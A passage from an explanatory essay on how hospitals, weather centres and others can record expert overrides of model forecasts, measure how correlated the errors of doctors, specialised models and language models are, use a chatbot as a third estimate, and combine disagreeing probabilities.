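A useful record takes a minute to fill in. For the confused patient, it might contain the following.

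| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 4% |
| Doctor's estimate | 20% |
| Reason, from a fixed list | New symptom that the model has no input for |
| The fact itself | Confused since 2 pm, confirmed by a second nurse |
| Action | Blood cultures and antibiotics |
| Outcome, added later | Sepsis, according to a reviewer who saw neither estimate |

The list of reasons should also include a wrong or missing input, a treatment the model doesn't account for, a type of case the model wasn't designed for, and judgement not based on a specific fact. Without that last option, doctors who act on a feeling will pick the closest other reason, and the hospital won't be able to find out whether such feelings are useful.

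Businesses have long kept records like this for sales forecasts, which they call forecast value added. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. A hospital should likewise separate overrides that raise the estimate from those that lower it, because a ward that fears missing a case may be good at one kind and poor at the other.

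As with doctors' estimates, one doctor's overrides are usually too few to show how reliable they are. If a doctor is right in 26 of 40 overrides, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 79%. Most hospitals will therefore have to compare overrides by reason rather than by doctor.

When treatment hides what would have happened without it, a reviewer can judge some cases from later tests. For the rest, a large hospital could use the bail study's method if its rota decides which doctor sees which patient.

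An override record can't reveal automation bias, because a doctor who follows a wrong estimate makes no entry. So each quarter the hospital should also review a random sample of cases in which the doctor followed the model, and check whether the notes contained a fact that should have changed the decision.

Developers can learn what the model is missing from the reasons for overriding that keep proving right. If overrides based on a patient's new confusion are usually correct, the hospital can ask the developers to add confusion to the model and have nurses record it in a standard form, which would give doctors one less reason to override.

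## Finding out how independent the estimates are

A doctor who suspects sepsis will feel surer if the model's score is high too. How much surer she should be depends on how often the two are wrong together. Suppose she and the model are each right about 80% of patients. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so the yes-or-no forecasts they agree on are right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together, both are wrong 16.8% of the time. The forecasts they agree on are then right only 82% of the time, barely more often than either source alone.

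### The effective number of opinions

A formula from survey statistics converts *n* sources into the number of independent sources that would be equally useful:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. If every source's errors have variance *v*, the average of *n* independent sources has an error variance of *v*/*n*. Correlated errors only partly cancel, so the variance of the average becomes *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing *v* by this gives the formula.

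| Correlation of errors | 2 sources count as | 5 sources | 20 sources | Any number of sources, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit in the last column is 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.8, a hospital that bought a hundred more models would still have the equivalent of no more than 1.25 independent models.

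The formula is only a guide. It assumes that the sources' errors have equal variances, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also misses any constant bias. If five models all underestimate every storm's wind speed by 10 knots, the rest of their errors may be uncorrelated, but their average will still be 10 knots too low. A coin toss is independent of every forecaster, so a source also needs some accuracy for its independence to be useful.

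*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven model families on judging how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority answer of 100 people taken as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected when nine independent judges of similar accuracy agree.

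### A sepsis model that used doctors' suspicions

A model can depend on experts through its inputs. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, used antibiotic orders, which reflect doctors' suspicions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy remained without such help, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. It counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. It then took the model's highest score in each stay up to each of three cut-off times.

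| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last cut-off, the model was no better than guessing, and the patients it flagged had sepsis about as often as patients in general. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the definition, so the last row describes the usual situation.

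An earlier cut-off also leaves less data, so losing the signs of clinicians' suspicion doesn't explain the whole fall. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the fall for Epic's model may therefore come from having less data. The method may also have slightly understated the performance of both models. Patients with sepsis typically met the definition 5 hours after admission, whereas the other patients typically stayed for 86 hours, which could give those patients more time to reach a high score.

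Even so, a doctor who orders a blood culture and then sees the score rise shouldn't treat the rise as a second opinion. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The usual definitions of sepsis make this problem easy to overlook. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the patient met a standard definition. A model can therefore predict the official onset hours in advance and still be slower than the doctor to spot sepsis. Epic's second version seems to depend less on doctors' actions, since it did nearly as well when researchers scored it against the first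 sign of clinical suspicion.

### Weather models that share a starting point

AI weather models have much in common with physics-based ones, even though the methods look quite different. *Powering the AI weather revolution*, from the European weather centre ECMWF, describes the ERA5 dataset as the default training data for most of the leading AI models. ERA5 is partly the product of a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between past observations. Most AI models also start each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system makes in the same way. *HealDA* (2026) lists GraphCast and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, among the models that need an analysis.

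In a 2026 memorandum, Niels Bormann and colleagues at ECMWF tested how forecasts change when this shared input gets worse. They withheld one type of observation at a time, such as satellite microwave readings or all data from weather stations, balloons and aircraft, and started the centre's AI model and its physics-based model from the same degraded analyses. Both models' forecasts worsened by broadly similar amounts. But for high-level winds in the tropics five days ahead, the AI model's error rose in most of the tests by at least twice the percentage that the physics-based model's did, although the AI model remained more accurate overall. The experiment measured the size of the errors, not their correlation. Still, if a faulty analysis leads to errors in both models' forecasts, agreement between them can't reveal the fault.

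The AI model can also depend on the physics-based system in less obvious ways. When the centre was preparing an upgrade that made its analyses more accurate, the AI model's forecasts at first became significantly worse. The new analyses differed from those it had learned from, so the centre had to train it further. Wessel and colleagues found that Google's AI ensembles had a weaker form of the physics-based ensemble's day-and-night error pattern, possibly inherited from their training data.

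*Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models on UK temperatures in the winter of 2024/25. Blending the UK Met Office's physics-based model with either of ECMWF's models, AI or physics-based, worked better than blending the two ECMWF models, which were not very diverse. Changing the forecasting centre seems to have brought more independence than changing from physics to AI. This may be partly because the Met Office model has a grid of about 2 km, while the study used both ECMWF models on a 0.25° grid (28 km from north to south), on which both would miss the same valleys.

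A large gap between an AI model's forecast and a physics-based model's is still a useful sign of an unfamiliar case. Agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may have started from the same mistake.

### Experts who have already seen the model

Swiss avalanche forecasters use the same measurements and snowpack simulations as their danger-level model, according to Sciena. It quotes Frank Techel as saying that the models "make different mistakes to us", which makes a second opinion valuable. But the shared simulations limit how different those mistakes can be. If they miss a weak layer in the snow, the model will miss it too, and so may the forecasters unless someone has dug a hole to check.

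A forecaster who sees the model's rating before making an estimate loses some of the remaining independence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right about 82% of the images with correct suggestions, but only 46% of those with wrong ones. A hospital that counted such a radiologist and the AI as two opinions would often be counting the AI's opinion twice.

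### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation of their errors was 0.77, so the three would count as 1.2 independent estimates.

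That figure exaggerates the problem, because some errors come from chance and no forecaster could avoid them. If many events each have a 50% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters will both say 50% every time. Their errors will be identical whether or not each event happens, so the correlation between their errors will be 1 even though neither has made a mistake.

Tasks with a knowable right answer avoid this difficulty. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent models. The correlation between leading models barely changed after adjusting for how hard each pair was. Using leading models from different companies helped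 little, since their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

A different kind of model adds more independence but doesn't always make the group more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller, weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models on legal questions was also less accurate than the best single model (84% against 91%), because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

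In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro hardly mattered, because each could replace the other. Leaving out Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most. It was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the rest. The researchers work for a forecasting company and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

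Human forecasters who consult these models could come to share their errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The site's combined human forecasts moved towards the forecasts that language models would later give, but no more than would be expected as people learned more about the likely outcome. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people's forecasts remain independent.

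### When advisers agree because the case is easy

Agreement may only identify easy cases, even when it looks like a sign of reliability. In October 2026, *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) tested seven AI advisers that predicted price changes for 232 assets, mostly shares, about three months ahead. Each adviser followed a different investment approach, but all seven ran on Google's Gemini models. The table sorts 928 forecasts by how much the advisers disagreed and compares their average forecast with a baseline that always predicts no change. Errors are in percentage points.

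| Disagreement among the advisers | Error of their average forecast | Error of predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Second quarter | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Third quarter | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Highest quarter | 21.1 | 21.2 |

Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that agreement is an excellent guide to when the advisers can be trusted. But the baseline, which involves no advice at all, does better in the same cases. The advisers agreed most about assets with steady prices, and steady prices are easier to predict. Keeping the quarter of forecasts with the lowest past volatility gave an average error of 8.0 points, lower than the 10.3 from keeping the quarter with the most agreement. (That advantage depended on the first of the four rounds of forecasts and vanished without it.)

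Agreement on whether a price would rise or fall was no better a guide. When at least six of the seven advisers agreed on the direction, they were right 53% of the time. When fewer agreed, the majority was right 54% of the time.

Ramdowar has a commercial interest in the advisers, having founded the company that develops them, though the results don't favour them. A more important weakness is that half of the average forecasts were for changes of about 3% or less. Such forecasts must have nearly the same error as a forecast of no change, so the study had little chance of finding skill in the advisers, whether or not they agreed. It also covers only four overlapping periods.

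The same problem arises in a hospital. A doctor and a sepsis model will agree about nearly every healthy 25-year-old having a knee operation, and both will nearly always be right. To learn whether their agreement reflects more than easy cases like these, the hospital has to compare their estimates among patients who looked equally at risk to begin with.

### Writing down the expert's estimate first

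The easiest way to protect an expert's independence is to record their estimate before they see the model's. Experiments suggest that this works, but that it also makes experts less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to enter a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. They took no longer over the task.

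*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them decide first. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than the AI's explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones.

Asking experts to commit to an estimate before they see the AI system's forecast keeps their estimate independent, but can make them too attached to it. A hospital can keep that independence by recording the doctor's first estimate and letting her change her mind freely afterwards.

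She still has to know how much the model adds, which experts find difficult. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays could see an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

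The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should estimate 31%. If the AI also gives 31%, based only on the same shadow, she should keep her estimate. But if she treats its prediction as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 64%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

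Saved first estimates also let a hospital measure the dependence. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model was wrong about 150 and the doctor about 220, and both were wrong about 90. Independent errors would have coincided in about 33 patients (0.15 × 0.22 × 1,000). For yes-or-no forecasts,

*r* = (share both wrong − *a* × *b*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two error rates. Here *r* is 0.39, so the doctor and the model count as 1.4 opinions. The estimate doesn't need to be precise. If *r* were anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the two would count as between 1.3 and 1.5.

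### Choosing a check

The table ranks four checks from the cheapest to the most expensive, though the cost of the last two varies widely.

| Check | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a simple baseline | Almost nothing once it is set up | Whether the sources agree only because the case is easy | Which source is right in this case |
| Record the expert's estimate first | A minute or two per case | What the expert thinks unaided and, over many cases, how far the errors coincide | Mistakes in data that the expert and model share |
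| Get a forecast that uses another method and other data | Little if another service publishes one, months of work if not | Mistakes specific to one model or its starting data | Faults in observations that both forecasts use |
| Take a new observation | From a minute for a repeat blood pressure reading to an aircraft flight into a hurricane | Wrong inputs, and changes since the forecasts | Whatever will only become clear later |

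The first two are practical to use routinely. The third works best when both the data and the method differ, which is difficult in weather forecasting. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes an ECMWF system that learns and forecasts directly from observations, without a physics-based analysis. Its errors should be more independent of those of the centre's other models, but a faulty satellite could still cause errors in all of them. The system may also be fragile. Bormann and colleagues report that when observations were missing, a very early version lost up to about a hundred times as much skill as the physics-based model.

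A new observation that none of the estimates has used is the most powerful check, because it can expose a mistake that every source shares. If two weather models start from an analysis that includes an aircraft's measurements, those measurements can't independently check that analysis. The same applies to a low blood pressure reading that has already led both the doctor and the model to raise an alarm. A nurse who takes the reading again with a different cuff may find that the first one was wrong.

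## Using a general-purpose model as a third estimate

When a doctor and a sepsis model disagree, it takes almost no effort to get a third estimate from a chatbot. The usefulness of that estimate depends more on what the chatbot's developers trained it to predict and what information it has about the case than on whether people call it "general".

### How specialised is a specialised model?

DeepMind's hurricane model is less specialised than it sounds. Ferran Alet, who leads the company's cyclone work, told AFP in an interview carried by The Straits Times that Google has no hurricane-specific model, only its everyday weather model pushed to its limits. But Michael Brennan, the hurricane centre's director, told KSL that hurricane-specific training was one reason for the better intensity forecasts. The centre had helped Google train the model on its "best tracks", its considered records of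 each storm's path and strength.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. Large air currents steer a hurricane, so global data help forecast its track, but its strength depends on processes near its core, which coarse global data blur. Meares (2025), in *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, reports that Google's team changed the model's design as well as its training data, so the storm records may explain only part of the improvement in intensity forecasts.

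Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner test in *AIFS-TC*. They added a correction, trained on cyclones from 2016 to 2024, to an existing AI weather model from the European weather centre without changing the model itself. Across 70 storms in 2025, the correction reduced the average error in wind speed from 28.9 knots to 10.8, about level with the 10.2 knots of DeepMind's model. In cases of rapid intensification, the error fell from 71.1 knots to 20.9.

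Nearly all the original forecasts were too low, but adding a fixed 29 knots would not have been enough. The average shortfall ranged from 11 knots in the northern Indian Ocean to 40 in the North Atlantic, so the correction had to be trained to add more for some storms than for others. It also used operational records of each storm's position and strength, and some of the gain probably came from this better information rather than from training.

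Broad training therefore does not in itself make a model worse at forecasting. A buyer should ask whether the model was also trained on recorded outcomes of the kind it will forecast and whether it receives current measurements of the case, since a chatbot usually lacks both.

### What a language model adds and lacks

A language model's main advantage is that it can use information nobody has turned into numbers. Suppose a sepsis model takes vital signs and laboratory values and gives a patient a 4% chance of sepsis. A letter from another hospital, scanned into his record last year, mentions that surgeons removed his spleen, which makes severe infections more likely. The sepsis model can't take the letter as input, and a busy doctor may never open it, but a language model can search the whole record in a minute or so. It can also help the doctor question an assumption, for example by pointing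 out that the patient's blood pressure is normal only because he is on a drug that raises it.

Forecasters already use language models to find such facts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how the company's system extracted Ethiopian election results from documents in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. It also acknowledges that such systems can't open some web pages and are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability.

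A language model has no live measurements unless someone supplies them, and it seldom has a track record on the specific task. Its answer may also change when someone rewords the question or asks it again, which makes its reliability harder to judge than a sepsis model's.

### Tests on the same patients

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, compared language models with specialised models on the same hospital patients. The tasks included predicting whether sepsis would begin within six hours and whether a patient would die in hospital. GRU-D is a neural network designed for measurements taken at irregular times. GPT-5.1 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B received each record as text and produced a probability, with no training on the task. The last row shows a version of Qwen3-4B that the researchers trained on patients with known outcomes.

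| Model | Sepsis: AUROC | Sepsis: AUPRC | Death: AUROC | Death: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU-D | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.1, untrained on the task | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained on the task | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the task | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is roughly the share of flagged patients who have the condition, averaged as the hospital lowers its threshold to catch more cases. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so the measure is informative when the condition is rare.

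GPT-5.1 came fairly close to GRU-D at predicting deaths but was far behind at predicting sepsis. This is probably because general medical knowledge is enough to recognise a gravely ill patient, whereas predicting when sepsis will begin depends on how the data set defines onset and on small preceding changes. GPT-5.1's sepsis probabilities were also badly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.084. The base rate must have been about 5% or less, since the nearly random Qwen3-4B had an AUPRC of only 0.05. Predicting the base rate for every patient would therefore have given a better Brier score than GPT-5.1's, at under 0.05.

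GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. But the last row of the table suggests that size and general ability were not the main obstacle. A small language model trained on the task, using explanations written by GPT-5.1, did about as well as GRU-D and far better than GPT-5.1 itself. The training made it a specialised model that could also explain its estimates in English.

Two other studies found similar results. In *GLoC-EHR* (2026), untrained language models had far lower AUROCs than every trained model when predicting deaths, long hospital stays and readmissions. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) tested freely downloadable language models, alone and in teams. The best AUROC for deaths was 0.76, and every method predicted readmissions at close to chance. Readmissions may have been hard to predict from those records,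 so the result for deaths is the fairer test of the models.

Asking a language model to reason before it answers can make its estimates less useful. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the AUROC further in *GLoC-EHR*, and Jang and colleagues found a likely cause. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the records of 3,228 patients and measured the probability it assigned internally to its chosen answer, death or survival. When it answered directly, these probabilities were spread between 50% and 100%. When it reasoned first, they were all at least 99.98%, so a doctor could not use them to decide whom to see first. In 72% of cases, the reasoning had ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the answer repeated it.

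Telling the model to weigh the evidence for both outcomes helped a little. When the researchers used the share of the model's ten answers that predicted death as its estimate, this instruction improved the Brier score from 0.211 to 0.185 but hardly changed the AUROC.

### Forecasting the news

Language models do much better on open-ended questions about world events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The summer gap is far too small to show which team is better (p = 0.935). However, four of the professionals individually outscored every AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Picking good chatbots therefore works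 better than averaging whichever ones are available.

AI systems also came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, the first time an AI system had won. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. The autumn Cup closes on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no final result yet.

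ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, as of July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets and similar sites, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On questions generated from public data series, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison uses a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

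### Why this skill may not carry over to a local hazard

The best forecasting systems search for evidence and often combine several language models. A doctor who types a question into a chatbot is using a different kind of system from the one that won the Cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the best systems, so this gap may soon close.

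Forecasts about elections and patients will still differ in the information available. The evidence about an election is mostly public, and a language model can read more of it than any person, whereas the evidence about a patient's next six hours is in his blood and on his monitor. Many ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, where a public price gives every forecaster a good starting point, but there is no such price for whether a particular patient will develop sepsis.

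Matching superforecasters also doesn't show that a system can match a storm model that receives aircraft data, or a nurse who can see the patient, because superforecasters are generalists who work from much the same public evidence as the system.

Doctors and emergency managers often also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate without antibiotics. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Newer systems have probably improved, but nobody yet knows by how much.

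Even on world events, forecasting skill varies by subject. Human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems that year. Starting from historical frequencies is usually a good method, but it tends to produce wrong forecasts when the underlying rate is changing fast.

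News forecasting can still be relevant to hazards. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Much of the evidence was in news and public health reports, so a good record on such questions is a reason to trust a system's forecast of the next outbreak.

### Estimates of cyber risk

Some hazards have too few recorded outcomes to train a specialised model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model with human experts on such a problem. Both estimated how much AI systems of various abilities would help a moderately skilled criminal group attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed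 them and revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the role of five imaginary experts.

The researchers divided the risk into parts:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The language model's estimates of the probabilities of completing the steps of an attack were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the three quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, the estimate of annual harm is eight times smaller if each is half the experts' figure, and 37 times smaller if each is 70% lower. In some cases, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

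The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because a probability can't exceed 100% and both the experts and the language model started from the same baseline figures for attacks without AI. A user who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that the language model was a good substitute for the experts, and would then have accepted a total far lower than the experts'.

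The language model's estimates also varied less than the experts' did, but this is weak evidence of real agreement because one model played all five roles. For some parts of the risk, it gave a lower estimate when the imagined AI system could solve harder tasks, although it was told that this system could solve all the easier ones too. The experts' estimates also had flaws. One expert gave the same estimates for every level of difficulty, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline.

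Nobody knows whose total is closer to the truth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing language models with experts before using them as estimators, but also points out that there are few data on harm that AI has actually caused. Without more such data, the comparison can catch gross errors but can't measure accuracy. When the two disagree about quantities, as they do here, the useful next step is to find which quantity causes the gap and look for data on it.

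### A procedure for asking

A language model's estimate is more useful if the user collects it in the same way each time.

1. **Ask without showing the other estimates.** Use a new conversation, and state the event, the time window and what treatment to assume. Remove the sepsis model's score and the doctor's own guess from the notes. An order for a blood culture also reveals her suspicion, so if it stays in, the answer is only partly independent. A hospital must also use a language model that it may lawfully give patient data. Licence terms prevented Jang and colleagues from testing GPT-5.1 on three of their five data sets.

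2. **Repeat the question in different words.** Use a new conversation each time, and ask at least once for the probability that the event will not happen. Suppose four answers are 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%, and the reversed question gives a 75% chance of no sepsis, which implies 25%. The median is 12%, but the wide range shows how little the exact figure means. Repetition reduces the effect of wording but can't remove an error that all the answers share.

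3. **Ask separately why the specialised model could be wrong.** Supply a list of that model's inputs, and ask for reasons why its estimate might be too high as well as too low. Each reason should come with the place in the record that supports it. A language model will nearly always produce some reasons on request, so a long list is not evidence that the estimate is wrong.

4. **Check every fact that could change the decision.** Even after training on the task, the language model that Jang and colleagues developed cited a measurement or value missing from the record in 1.3% of its explanations, or about 13 patients in 1,000. A fact that proves true must still meet the same conditions as any other reason for an override.

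5. **Save the answers and score them.** Record the estimate, the wording and the version of the language model before the outcome is known, then compare it with the other sources on the same cases. Old public events make a poor test, because a language model may have learned from news reports that Hurricane Melissa reached Category 5. When the developer releases a new version, the hospital needs to test it again, for example on private cases it has saved.

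### When to use it for questions and when for a number

Where a specialised model has a good local record, a language model without one is most useful for raising questions. Suppose the language model gives the patient without a spleen a 30% chance of sepsis, and the sepsis model gives him 4%. The doctor should open the letter and check that it is about him, rather than choose a figure in between just because she has two. If it is, she can estimate how much a missing spleen raises the risk for patients with similar readings, and adjust the 4% accordingly. If another patient's letter was misfiled in his record, the 30% is unjustified and the letter gives her no reason to change the 4%.

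The hospital can score these questions too, by counting how often they lead to a fact that is true, missing from the sepsis model's data and important enough to change the estimate. If only 2 questions in 100 do, and a nurse needs five minutes to check each question, finding one useful fact takes about four hours. That may be worthwhile for patients near the action threshold but not for the whole ward.

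A language model's estimate deserves more attention when there is no specialised model and most of the evidence is public. For example, a hospital trying to predict whether a strike will close its emergency department next month has no specialised model to consult and may have no expert either. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company offers forecasts in ten minutes for a few dollars. An AI system that has done well on similar questions is a reasonable source for such a forecast.

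If there are enough past cases with known outcomes, a language model can also help build the missing specialised model. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, took a few hours to design and train the cyclone correction described above. Allen and colleagues report that one scientist set the goal, chose the data and decided how to judge the result. Claude's first version was needlessly complicated, so she had Claude simplify it, which did not make the forecasts worse. The researchers then tested the correction on storms from a year they had kept out of its development. A hospital could do the same with its own records and measure the model's errors before anyone relies on it.

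## Combining the estimates and acting on them

A specialised flood model gives a riverside town a 40% chance of flooding tomorrow, and a hydrologist gives the same event a 10% chance. Both have decent records, and neither forecast contains an obvious mistake. The town must decide today whether to put up its temporary barriers.

### Ways to turn two estimates into one

The town could rely on one source alone. This works well if it knows which source is better for the case at hand, but the best source often changes. *Tropical Cyclone Track Overview, Challenges, and Forecast Philosophy* (Brennan, 2017) reported that no model was clearly the best at two-day track forecasts across the storms of 2016. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. For Isaias, the official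 forecasts of strength were 20% to 40% more accurate than the model's.

Averaging the two probabilities equally gives 25%. Another method averages their log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is the same as multiplying powers of the odds:

combined odds = (model's odds)^*w* × (hydrologist's odds)^(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the model's share of the weight. The odds here are 0.67 and 0.11. With equal weights, the combined odds are √(0.67 × 0.11), or 0.27, which is a probability of 21%.

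Which average is better depends on why the sources disagree. If the town thinks one of them has the right probability but can't tell which, the ordinary average is correct, because the town faces an even chance of a 40% risk and a 10% risk. Log-odds averaging makes more sense when each source has weighed the evidence imperfectly. It also handles new evidence consistently, in that a river reading that triples both sources' odds triples the combined odds too, which isn't generally true of the ordinary average. But a single estimate of 0% makes the log-odds average 0% whatever the other estimate is, so the town should first replace extreme estimates with something like 1% or 99%.

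The right answer is sometimes higher than both estimates, in which case any average of them is too low. Suppose the river floods on 5% of days at this time of year. Both estimates are above 5%, so both sources have evidence that a flood is more likely than usual tomorrow. If their evidence were completely separate, we could multiply the odds from the two estimates and divide by the usual odds. This gives 0.67 × 0.11 / 0.053, or 1.4, which is a probability of 58%. But both sources probably rely on the same rainfall forecast, which this calculation would count twice.

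### Weighting by past error

For quantities such as the height of the river, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). If two sources are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, and those errors have a correlation of *r*, then

weight on source 1 = (*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂).

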